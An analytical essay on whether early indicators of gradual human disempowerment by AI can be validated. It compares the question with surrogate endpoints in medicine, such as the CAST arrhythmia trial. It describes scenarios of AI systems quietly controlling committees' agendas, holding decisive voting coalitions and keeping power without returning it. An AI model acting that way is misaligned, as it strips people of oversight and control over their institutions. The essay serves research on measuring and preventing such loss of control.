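# Testing early indicators of lost human control over society without an observable final outcome

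## Surrogate endpoints and the idea of losing control gradually

Some artificial intelligence (AI) risk researchers argue that people could lose control of their societies without any takeover, as companies, governments and other institutions hand one task after another to AI systems. If they are right, it would be valuable to have early indicators, which are measurements that change while people can still do something about the loss of control. Such indicators are much harder to test than to propose, because there is no recorded case of a society losing control to AI against which to check their predictions.

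Medicine has long faced a milder form of this problem. Doctors want to know whether a treatment works without waiting years to see which patients survive, so they measure something that changes sooner. These early measurements have sometimes misled them badly, and they found out because they could eventually count the deaths.

### Endpoints and the heartbeat trial

The final outcome of a treatment, or true endpoint, is the result that matters in itself. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by US drug regulators and government medical researchers (the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group), describes a clinical outcome as how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that investigators use in place of the final outcome to judge a treatment. It has no value to the patient in itself. For example, patients can't feel their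 cholesterol level, but they take drugs to lower it because they expect this to reduce their risk of a heart attack.

A hard endpoint is a final outcome that investigators can record with little judgement, and death is the standard example. Many other final outcomes take more judgement to record. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, count pain as a true measure of benefit in arthritis, though investigators learn about pain mostly by asking patients.

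A leading indicator is a measurement that should change before the final outcome does. The glossary's nearest term is the prognostic biomarker, a measurement that identifies how likely a patient is to suffer some later event. A leading indicator only has to predict the final outcome, while a surrogate has to keep tracking it after somebody intervenes. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a measurement that predicted the outcome well failed to track it once patients were treated.

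The reasoning behind the trial looked sound. In the standard account, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* retells, a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The damaged heart is then prone to extra beats that start in the ventricles, its main pumping chambers, and these can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Survivors with such beats had a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would prevent the deaths. Fleming and Powers estimate that over a quarter of a million American patients a year received them before the trial's results came out.

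Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry conditions. Patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable monitor. If the heart attack was more than 90 days earlier, their heart also had to be pumping out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The investigators excluded anyone whose irregular rhythm caused fainting.

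The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that worked. Of the 2,309 people who entered this phase, 1,727 (75%) had extra beats that one of three drugs suppressed (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only those 1,727 were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. A drug had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient in the comparison, so if suppressing the beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

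In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. Of 730 patients on the two drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but 33 of these events occurred on the drugs and 9 on placebo. In the final analysis, as summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died after an average of ten months. The death rate was therefore about 2.4 times as high on the drugs (8.3% against 3.5%), slightly less than the tripling Fleming and Powers later described. The investigators continued testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

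Only a count of deaths, compared with the deaths in a similar group not taking the drug, would have exposed the error. The extra beats could not reveal it, because their disappearance was the measure of success. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the existing drug-company data covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of the danger. Some people who have had a heart attack die anyway, so a doctor who lost one of them on flecainide had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Less serious harms did not reveal the danger either, since the investigators found fainting, heart failure and new non-fatal heart attacks about equally common in the two groups.

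The same warning had appeared in a smaller trial in 1980. Investigators gave lorcainide, a drug of the same class, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine patients on the drug and one on placebo had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* compares those deaths with heart recordings from the sixth week, which showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. They attributed the deaths to chance, and the results were not published until 1993, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts. The sixth-week recordings could include only patients who were still alive and in the study, so the measurement that made the drug look good left out those who had died.

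After CAST, extra beats still identified patients at greater risk. The mistake was to assume that suppressing the beats would remove the danger. Fleming and Powers repeat a slogan that Fleming had coined with a colleague, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They attribute the failure to effects of the drugs on the heart that the beat count did not capture. Cardiologists still disagree about how widely the result applies. A 2025 review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, links the deaths to scarred hearts with a poor blood supply and criticizes guidelines for warning against the drugs in other heart conditions without relevant data. A surrogate can therefore fail in one kind of patient while its validity in another remains unsettled, a problem separate from the statistical criteria it has to meet.

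Doctors could make even the weaker claim, that extra beats forecast sudden death, only because they had followed patients with and without extra beats until some had died.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the outcome that worries researchers in the AI case. Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly described a very capable system suddenly seizing power. This paper examines what would happen if AI merely kept improving in steps and people kept adopting it for ordinary reasons.

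They start by asking why large social systems serve people at all. This is partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems have needed people in order to run. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that treats people badly enough runs short of all three. A culture needs people to produce its songs, stories and beliefs and to pass them on, and practices that ruined the people who followed them tended not to last. This need gives people some influence over institutions even where no law does.

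AI that can do the work and the thinking more cheaply would reduce the need for people. A firm that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and competitors that keep their staff fall behind. A state that draws its revenue from automated industry and runs its offices with AI depends less on the goodwill of its citizens. Nobody has to intend the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues say it could come from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without any single transformative advance in what AI can do. They also expect the losses to reinforce one another, since economic power brings political influence, and both shape the culture through which people decide what to want and what to resist.

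Disempowerment in this sense means that people lose effective influence over what happens to them. It differs from delegation, which is only handing over tasks or decisions. For example, a driver who lets a navigation program choose the route can take that choice back at the next junction. The thesis concerns the point at which people in general could no longer take back what they had delegated.

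Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative and an absolute form of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than today, while AI systems account for a growing share of economic activity and decisions, and human wishes have less and less influence on society's direction. Under absolute disempowerment, people's own lives also get worse. In the economic version, they can no longer earn enough to secure food, housing or energy in competition with more productive users of the same resources. The paper also applies the distinction to culture and the state. For instance, citizens could live comfortably or suffer under a government they cannot influence.

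Absolute disempowerment would eventually appear in statistics on hunger, income and mortality, which are among the most objective social endpoints. Relative disempowerment might not appear in any of them, because a population could grow richer and healthier every year while gradually losing influence.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that the loss could become effectively irreversible. People would lack the means to take control back, even though nothing physical would prevent it, because the wages, taxes, votes and cultural authority they might have used to insist on a change would already have stopped mattering. An early indicator is attractive for this reason, since a late one would reveal the loss only when people could no longer reverse it.

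This argument rests on mechanism, as the case for suppressing extra heartbeats did in 1987. Each step is plausible, but the whole could still be wrong. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. On his reading, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice, interpret and organise, as they have done with earlier technologies, so that the process could branch or reverse. Defenders of the thesis can answer that strikes and boycotts work by withholding something the other side needs, and that AI would weaken this leverage. The disagreement is then about whether people would push back while they still had something to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues do not treat the bad ending as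 fixed, since they call for regulation, international coordination and more data collection to prevent it. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think an unopposed slide less likely, but it does not rule one out, and neither side has a completed case to cite.

The outcome would also have no obvious date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their causes and structure, describes gradual loss of control as caused by many AI systems embedded in society, without a single responsible agent or defining event. A death certificate records the time of death, but people disagree about what would count as the corresponding moment for a society.

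### An indicator with no outcome to set beside it

Suppose a government wants warning of this process and tracks one number, the share of decisions in a sector that take effect without human review. If banks decide 1,000 consumer loan applications in a month and staff review 150 of them, the share is 85%. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring, among other things, a similar measure, the share of corporate decisions that AI makes. They concede that "we lack external reference points".

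The number has the same attractions as the count of extra heartbeats. Auditors could measure it, it could change years before anything dramatic happened, and it is close to the mechanism that the thesis describes.

The share could rise from 20% to 85% over five years in each of two countries. In one, the banks keep trained loan officers, and managers can switch off the automated system and work more slowly for a while. In the other, the officers have left the trade, the lending rules exist only inside the models, and a bank that returned to human review would lose its customers within weeks. The first country has delegated a great deal, but the second may have lost control that it cannot recover, at least in this sector. The indicator does not distinguish between these cases.

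The problem seen in CAST arises when somebody acts on the surrogate. A legislature alarmed by the 85% could require a human signature on every loan. The share of unreviewed decisions would fall to zero on the day the law took effect, and by that measure the law would look like a complete success. If each clerk then signed several hundred decisions an hour without reading them, people would have no more influence over lending than before, and the government would have lost its warning signal.

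The cardiologists could find their mistake because they had records of both heartbeats and deaths for the same patients, and a placebo group that showed what would have happened without treatment. The final analysis covered 1,498 patients and 89 deaths. The government in this example would have only the counterpart of the heartbeat record, the share of lending decisions that go unreviewed. To learn whether a high share predicts lost control, it would need records of sectors or societies where people eventually lost control and of others where they kept it. To learn whether lowering the share helps, it would need to know what happened in those that lowered it. Without a recorded outcome comparable to the deaths, nobody knows whether an 85% share indicates anything beyond how lending decisions are made.

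## What the final outcome would be and why it is not seen in time

For lost control over society to serve as a final outcome, as deaths did for the heart drugs, it would need a definition precise enough that two observers with the same records would agree on whether it had happened. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and an observer would have to look for something different under each.

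*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". To detect this, an observer would have to record whether people's wishes change what happens, which is harder than recording what happens. In the paper's example, modern tools have helped artists in many Indigenous communities in North America make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but the communities remain marginal within the states around them. A count of artworks or audience members would rise without measuring the communities' influence.

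According to the literature survey in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), most writers use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people lose control of an AI system, for instance because human oversight fails to constrain it. That would be much easier to log. Operators could record that a system did something they had forbidden, and that they tried to stop it at a certain hour and failed. But Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests while every AI system does what its instructions require, in which case there would be no such incidents to log.

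*human empowerment in an ai society*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines disempowerment much more broadly, as any loss of human influence over decisions and the future, including "people enforcing their wills upon others". By that standard, an observer would find disempowerment in every society with a written history, long before AI.

### Counting the groups that can decide

The most exact proposal so far is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from RAND, a US policy research organisation. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions.

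In social choice theory, a coalition is any group of participants in a decision. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Minimal coalitions show whose support is necessary, which larger ones don't, because a decisive coalition stays decisive when extra members join.

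In a city committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can pass a proposal, so there are sixteen decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and the whole committee. Only the groups of three are minimal, and each member belongs to six of them.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. In the committee, the power to decide is spread evenly, a decision takes three members, and all of them are human.

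They describe three ways AI could change this. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, the city might abolish two of the five seats because software now does those members' work. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, as they would if the city gave some of the seats to AI. Under AI agenda control, people still cast all the votes, but AI chooses the options they vote on. The table applies the standard definitions to these cases and to some others that matter.

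| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, majority rule | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Two seats abolished, three people left | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people voting on an AI's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| One person decides everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
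| Five people who must be unanimous | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Once two AIs have seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is made up entirely of people. When a third AI takes a seat, the two remaining people can no longer pass anything by themselves, but the three AIs can. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so an observer who tracked only those would miss the change.

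Even the composition depends on how the observer counts members. If the three AI seats run copies of the same model, which always vote alike, it would be reasonable to treat them as one member with three votes, and that member would be the only minimal coalition. The same committee, voting in the same way, would then have one AI that decides everything instead of ten possible winning trios. The committee's rules don't determine which count is right, because that depends on how the copies behave.

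Agenda control is even harder to observe. Suppose developers submit 40 proposals for a vacant site and an AI passes only three to the committee. The votes and minutes look the same as before, but the committee cannot choose any of the other 37. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible" because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. To detect this, an observer would need the full list of proposals and some idea of what the committee would have chosen from it.

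Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices", and suggest monitoring how far a society is from it. This state looks like a point of no return, because a coalition that decides everything also decides who will have a say in future, so nobody outside it can vote the arrangement away.

A human dictatorship would meet this description. A committee chair who decides everything alone is a single minimal coalition with one member, and three generals who must all agree are a single minimal coalition with three. A committee of five that requires unanimity also meets the description, although most people would think of unanimity as a protection. The terminal state therefore identifies lost human control only if the observer also checks who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux seems to have this in mind, because in the interview he describes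 an end state in which AIs are in control.

Dictatorships also give reason to doubt that the structure alone makes the loss irreversible. People have overthrown many dictators who faced no formal check, partly because a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders. Boudreaux told RAND's interviewer that recovering from control by AI would be harder for three reasons. The AIs would have to decide to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from all the institutions that had come to rely on it would be costly and complicated. These claims are plausible, but none of them follows from the mathematics of coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess separately whether they could restore human decision-making.

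The count is easy for one committee with written rules. For a whole country, an observer would need to know the participants, the decision rule and the source of the options for millions of decisions in companies, agencies and households, most of them made without a written rule. Boudreaux suggests following trends instead, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall within the AI's authority. He says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model affects human decision-making. These trends would be useful, but they are also early indicators, so someone would still have to show that they predict the final outcome.

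### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues base their definition of control on what people want rather than on who votes. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states, any of which would do. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it will happen whatever people do. Someone who wants to win the lottery and does so isn't in control either, because they won by luck.

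On their account, staying in control takes four things. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop in which they sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. Finally, the departments, contractors or machines that do the work must have goals that fit the overall one.

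People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. One of the paper's examples is a court system swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI. Judges would still make every ruling, so a count of decisive coalitions would not change, but the courts would be worse at establishing what happened.

Control also comes in degrees, and different people can have it at different levels. For example, a bank's managers could lose control over individual loans while still controlling lending policy, and the bank's customers might have had little control over either. Chin and colleagues say that people have been losing control in lesser ways for a long time. This helps anyone who wants to test indicators, because some outcomes can already be recorded. It is not yet known whether an indicator that predicts losses in a court or a bank would also predict a loss by humanity as a whole.

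To apply the definition, an observer has to specify whose goals count, which goals, and how often people must achieve them. Suppose a city council wants to complete 95% of housing repairs within 30 days. Its own staff completed 96% on time, but an AI-run contractor now completes 80%, so the council has lost some control over repairs. If the council had wanted only 75%, the same figures would show no loss. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the people who set the goals and to the context, so two observers could disagree without either being mistaken.

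A record of goals achieved would also not reveal a problem with how people came to set those goals. If residents got all their news from AI systems, they might come to want whatever the city's AI already provided, and the success rate could reach 100%. The council could also get the repairs it wanted without being in control, if the contractor would have delivered the same repairs whatever the council asked for. Even years of records of satisfied councils would not reveal this, so somebody would have to change the goal and see whether the repairs changed too.

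Some scholars doubt that people control their societies at all. Chin and colleagues discuss one view that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but not command it, and another that people can't lose control of AI because they never had it. They reply that people who steer a system with incentives and constraints are in control "imperfectly, but meaningfully". That seems right, but measuring how much control people had lost by 2040 would require knowing how much they had in 2026, and nobody has that figure.

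### A loss that is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets the most demanding condition. It defines humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. People might still be alive and prosperous. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and temporary loss of control would not meet the condition.

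Separate quantities describe the present state and the prospects. The first, *H*(*t*), stands for people's effective influence at time *t* and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The second, *Q*, is the probability of avoiding permanent loss of that influence, given a specified hazardous process. If *F* is that process and *E* is that loss, then *Q* = P(not *E* | *F*).

The two countries in the lending example, which had the same share of unreviewed decisions, might both have an *H* of 0.1 today, while *Q* might be 0.9 for the one that kept its trained staff and 0.1 for the one that lost them. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that their scale for influence is uncalibrated and has no threshold. They add that a low value of either quantity does not establish that the loss has become permanent.

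This definition comes closest to what worries people about gradual disempowerment, because a loss that people could easily reverse would matter much less. It is also the hardest to apply, because an observer has to show that people have no realistic way to regain control, now or later.

### Five obstacles to recording the outcome

Nobody can score an indicator until researchers agree on what it should predict. Current definitions conflict. A country under one human ruler has reached RAND's terminal state and counts as disempowered in the LessWrong essay, but it has not lost control to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and says one is lacking even for military systems alone. Researchers could agree on a definition, as investigators in a medical trial do when they decide in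 advance what will count as a heart attack. Agreement would be harder here because it involves values as well as measurement. People would have to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose.

Another problem is that the loss of control may have no clear date. The same paper warns that small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people had already ceded their authority. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a version in which small disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That event would have a date, but much of the damage would have come earlier. Historians might later place the loss within a range of years, so it could still be observed, but only late. A wide range would also make it hard to test whether an indicator gave early warning. For example, an indicator that rose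 sharply in 2035 would have given ten years' notice of a loss in 2045 but none of a loss in 2034.

No record of the present can establish that a loss of influence is permanent, because a later recovery would disprove it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapsed civilisations, which might recover after any given date. A long period without recovery makes permanence more likely, but how much more depends heavily on the yearly chance of recovery, which nobody has measured. Suppose people in some society lost their influence fifty years ago and have not regained it. At the time, analysts thought it equally likely that the loss was permanent or that the society had a 2% chance of recovering each year. A society with that chance would go fifty years without recovering about 36% of the time (0.98^50), so the analysts should raise their probability of permanence from 50% to 1/(1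 + 0.36), or about 73%. If the yearly chance were only 0.2%, the same fifty years would raise it to just 52.5%.

Nobody can observe the outcome in its strictest form, a permanent loss of human control to AI. At most, an observer could record that people have lost influence and have not regained it so far. Doctors can certify death, which is also permanent, because a vast number of earlier cases have shown that nobody recovers once certain signs are present, but no such experience exists for societies that have lost control to AI.

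The institutions that would record a loss of human control might by then rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI decisions in government could become too complex for people to review, and that any review might depend on more AI. Suppose a national statistics office used one AI system both to classify decisions as human or automated and to judge whether citizens still influenced policy. If the system overstated the human role, it would distort the indicator and the measured outcome in the same direction, so the two would agree and the indicator would appear valid.

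What survives outside the delegated institutions determines whether this obstacle delays observation or prevents it. If another country, an independent archive or enough people with first-hand memories remained, somebody could correct the record later. Without any of these, people might never have a checkable record of the loss.

Finally, there is only one world economy. The heart trial had a placebo group, and one patient's treatment did not affect another's heart. Countries trade, compete and can buy AI from the same companies, so a country that tried to serve as the untreated case would still feel the effects of AI elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe the disempowerment they fear as "global and permanent", so it would be a single case with nothing to compare it to. Survivors might later see clearly that people had lost control, but hundreds of measurements would have risen beforehand,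 and survivors could not tell from one case which of them had been real warnings.

### Whether conflict would reveal the loss

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition. He expects serious attempts at revolt, as in earlier periods of disruptive technological change. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

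If he is right, the process would leave more evidence than the gradual scenarios suggest. Strikes, lawsuits and riots have dates, and they produce records in newspapers, union files and courts that do not depend on government statistics. People would also win some of these disputes. Each attempt to take back a decision, whether it succeeded or failed, would give researchers a small outcome to compare with earlier measurements.

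Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, because their institutions differ. This would provide some of the variation that a single world economy lacks. Comparing the three would give far weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since they differ in many other ways and influence one another.

Open conflict might not reveal a loss of control, because it could be rarest where the loss was greatest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose leverage once AI can do the work, and that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on institutions. Few protests could then mean either that people were content or that they had no way to protest, and a count of demonstrations would be the same in both cases. Companies could also use their growing wealth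 to shape policy and public opinion, so that fewer people saw anything to protest about.

Successful protest could also mislead an observer. Suppose workers displaced by AI win a generous state income. This would look like a victory, and the workers would regain some economic security, but they would also become more politically dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the state than citizens whose taxes it needs.

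Jedlička concedes part of this, noting that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and that even participants often fail to foresee major upheavals. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out.

The reply is strongest for a late stage, when AI has already replaced much of the workforce and the police. Before then, states and companies still need people, who can make trouble that others will notice. Conflict is therefore more promising as evidence of early and partial losses of control than of the final one. Whatever the stage, it would not help show that the loss is permanent.

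Resistance would also make it harder to test any indicator that people took seriously. Jedlička argues that expecting very advanced AI could itself mobilise enough people to redirect or stop its development, making the prediction self-defeating. A published warning of lost control could have the same effect. If people acted on it and kept control, the warning might have been correct and useful, or there might never have been any danger. Nobody could tell which, because there is only one world to observe.

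## What validation requires and what remains without the final outcome

Medical statisticians have spent almost forty years working out how to show that a surrogate can replace a final outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list more than thirty approaches. All the main ones require recorded final outcomes, but they differ in whose outcomes they need and how many. For lost control over society, a method that can draw on outcomes from other places or periods might still be usable when the others are not.

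Validation means showing with data that a surrogate or indicator predicts the final outcome, or effects on it, well enough for a stated use.

### Tests within a single trial

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition of a surrogate. He counts a measurement as a surrogate if a test of whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the final outcome. A treatment should then change the outcome if and only if it changes the surrogate.

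Checking this directly would take a large number of experiments, so statisticians check four criteria instead. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the final outcome, and let *f*(*T* | *S*) be the distribution of the final outcome among patients with a given value of the surrogate. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write the criteria like this:

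- *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*): the treatment affects the final outcome.
- *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*): the surrogate predicts the final outcome.
- *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*): among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome.

Only the first can be checked without recording *T*.

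The last criterion is the hardest to meet. Prentice considers whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer as the outcome in trials of mammography. Among women with that diagnosis, the death rate would have to be the same whether or not they had been screened, and the same would have to hold among women without it. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, yet narrow enough that screening makes no further difference to the cancers it includes. A threshold for delegation, such as 85% of lending decisions going unreviewed, would have to meet both conditions too.

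A trial in macular degeneration, a disease in which people gradually lose their sight, shows how much validation depends on the final outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, use data on 190 patients. The final outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. By six months, 38 of 103 patients on placebo (37%) and 47 of 87 on the drug interferon-alpha (54%) had lost at least two lines. By one year, 39 on placebo (38%) and 47 on the drug (54%) had lost at least three, so the drug did harm. The surrogate also predicted the outcome well, since 68 of the 85 patients with the early loss went on to the later one, compared with 18 of the 105 without it.

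The fourth criterion requires comparing patients with the same surrogate value. Among those with the early loss, 79% on placebo and 81% on the drug had the later loss. Among those without it, the figures were 14% and 23%. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that the trial meets all four criteria. The gap between 14% and 23% rests on nine patients in each group, so chance could easily explain it, but so could harm from the drug that the six-month eye test missed. If the trial had stopped at six months, the investigators could have made only the first of the four comparisons.

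Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, objects that the fourth criterion gives a guarantee in only one direction. If it holds, a treatment that affects the final outcome must also affect the surrogate. But a treatment can affect the surrogate without affecting the final outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs had constructed an example of this with 500 patients in each group:

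| Surrogate value | Untreated patients | Treated patients | Risk of the final outcome in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| High | 150 | 250 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 56% |

The treatment moves 100 patients down from the middle category and 100 up. The surrogate has changed, but the extra bad outcomes at the top exactly cancel those avoided at the bottom, so 280 people in each group have the final outcome. Prentice anticipated such cases. He excluded effects that cancel out exactly and thought that excluding them would usually do no harm. Buyse and Molenberghs also prove that the problem disappears when the surrogate has only two values and predicts the outcome. This problem could therefore affect the share of unreviewed decisions, which can take any value from 0% to 100%, but not a yes-or-no record of whether the share has passed 85%.

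The direction of inference that Berger accepts would be valuable in a warning system, because officials could conclude from an unchanged indicator that a new policy had not increased the risk of losing control. That conclusion would be justified only if the fourth criterion held, and officials would need outcome data to check whether it did.

Researchers would also have to check the indicator again for each kind of policy, because under Prentice's definition a measure is a surrogate only for the particular treatments being compared. In his example, blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. An indicator that worked for rules on loan review might similarly fail for a tax on automation.

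In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for, because failing to find a remaining effect doesn't prove there is none. Their proportion explained is PE = 1 − *β*<sub>S</sub>/*β*, where *β* is the treatment's effect on the final outcome and *β*<sub>S</sub> is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If adjustment reduces the effect from 10 to 2, the surrogate explains 80% of it.

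Despite its name, the result can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. In two large ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues used the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. The treatment effect on survival was 0.149 before adjustment for the surrogate and −0.051 afterwards, so the surrogate "explained" 134% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%. When they reanalysed the eye trial using the number of letters each patient could read, the estimate was 61%, with an interval from −19% to 141%. According to Buyse and Molenberghs, the estimate is precise enough to be useful only when the treatment has a massive effect on the final outcome, which is rare. Without outcome data, neither of the two effects in the formula can be calculated.

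Frangakis and Rubin introduced principal stratification in 2002. As Weir and Taylor explain it, investigators group patients by the surrogate values each would have with and without the treatment. For the surrogate to be valid, the treatment must not change the final outcome among patients whose surrogate value would be the same either way. In the lending example, some banks would pass the 85% threshold with or without a new law. If the indicator were valid in this sense, the law would not change how many of those banks lost control.

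Researchers cannot observe the same bank both with and without the law, so they cannot directly see which group it belongs to. They need further assumptions to infer the group, even when they have recorded every final outcome. The method therefore requires more than Prentice's criteria do, and it does not solve the problem of missing outcomes.

### Effects across many trials

A single trial gives only one comparison of a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, so Buyse and colleagues combine many trials and measure two kinds of association. Individual-level association shows whether patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level association shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In the arrhythmia trial, extra heartbeats predicted death in individual patients, but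 suppressing them did not prevent it.

In the simpler version of the method, statisticians estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *α*<sub>i</sub>, and its effect on the final outcome, *β*<sub>i</sub>, in each trial *i*. They then examine how closely *β*<sub>i</sub> follows *α*<sub>i</sub> across trials, usually with *R*², which is 1 if the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome and 0 if it does not help predict it.

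This takes a lot of data. Buyse and colleagues had four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients, 952 of whom had progressed or died. Four trials were too few for the second step, so they divided the two larger ones by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units to compare. They argue that differences between trials help, because a relationship that holds across different patients and drug regimens is more likely to hold in the next trial.

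In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) describe a way to test predictions made from surrogates. The analyst hides one trial's effect on the final outcome, predicts it from the surrogate and the other trials, and checks whether the real figure falls within the predicted range, then repeats this for every trial. This closely resembles how people would use the surrogate in practice, but it works only because the hidden effects had been measured.

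Many surrogates do badly in such comparisons. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of cancer trials that measured how closely treatment effects on surrogates correlated with treatment effects on overall survival. The correlation was low (0.7 or less) for 52% of the surrogates and high (0.85 or more) for 23%. Cancer researchers chose these surrogates knowing far more about the disease than anyone knows about how societies might lose control to AI. This is a reason to expect that many plausible indicators of lost control would also fail, though nobody can estimate how many from cancer trials.

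To use the multi-trial method on society, researchers would need dozens of comparisons between places where a policy changed delegation and places where it did not. Banks or government agencies might provide enough cases of smaller losses of control, but a global loss would provide at most one.

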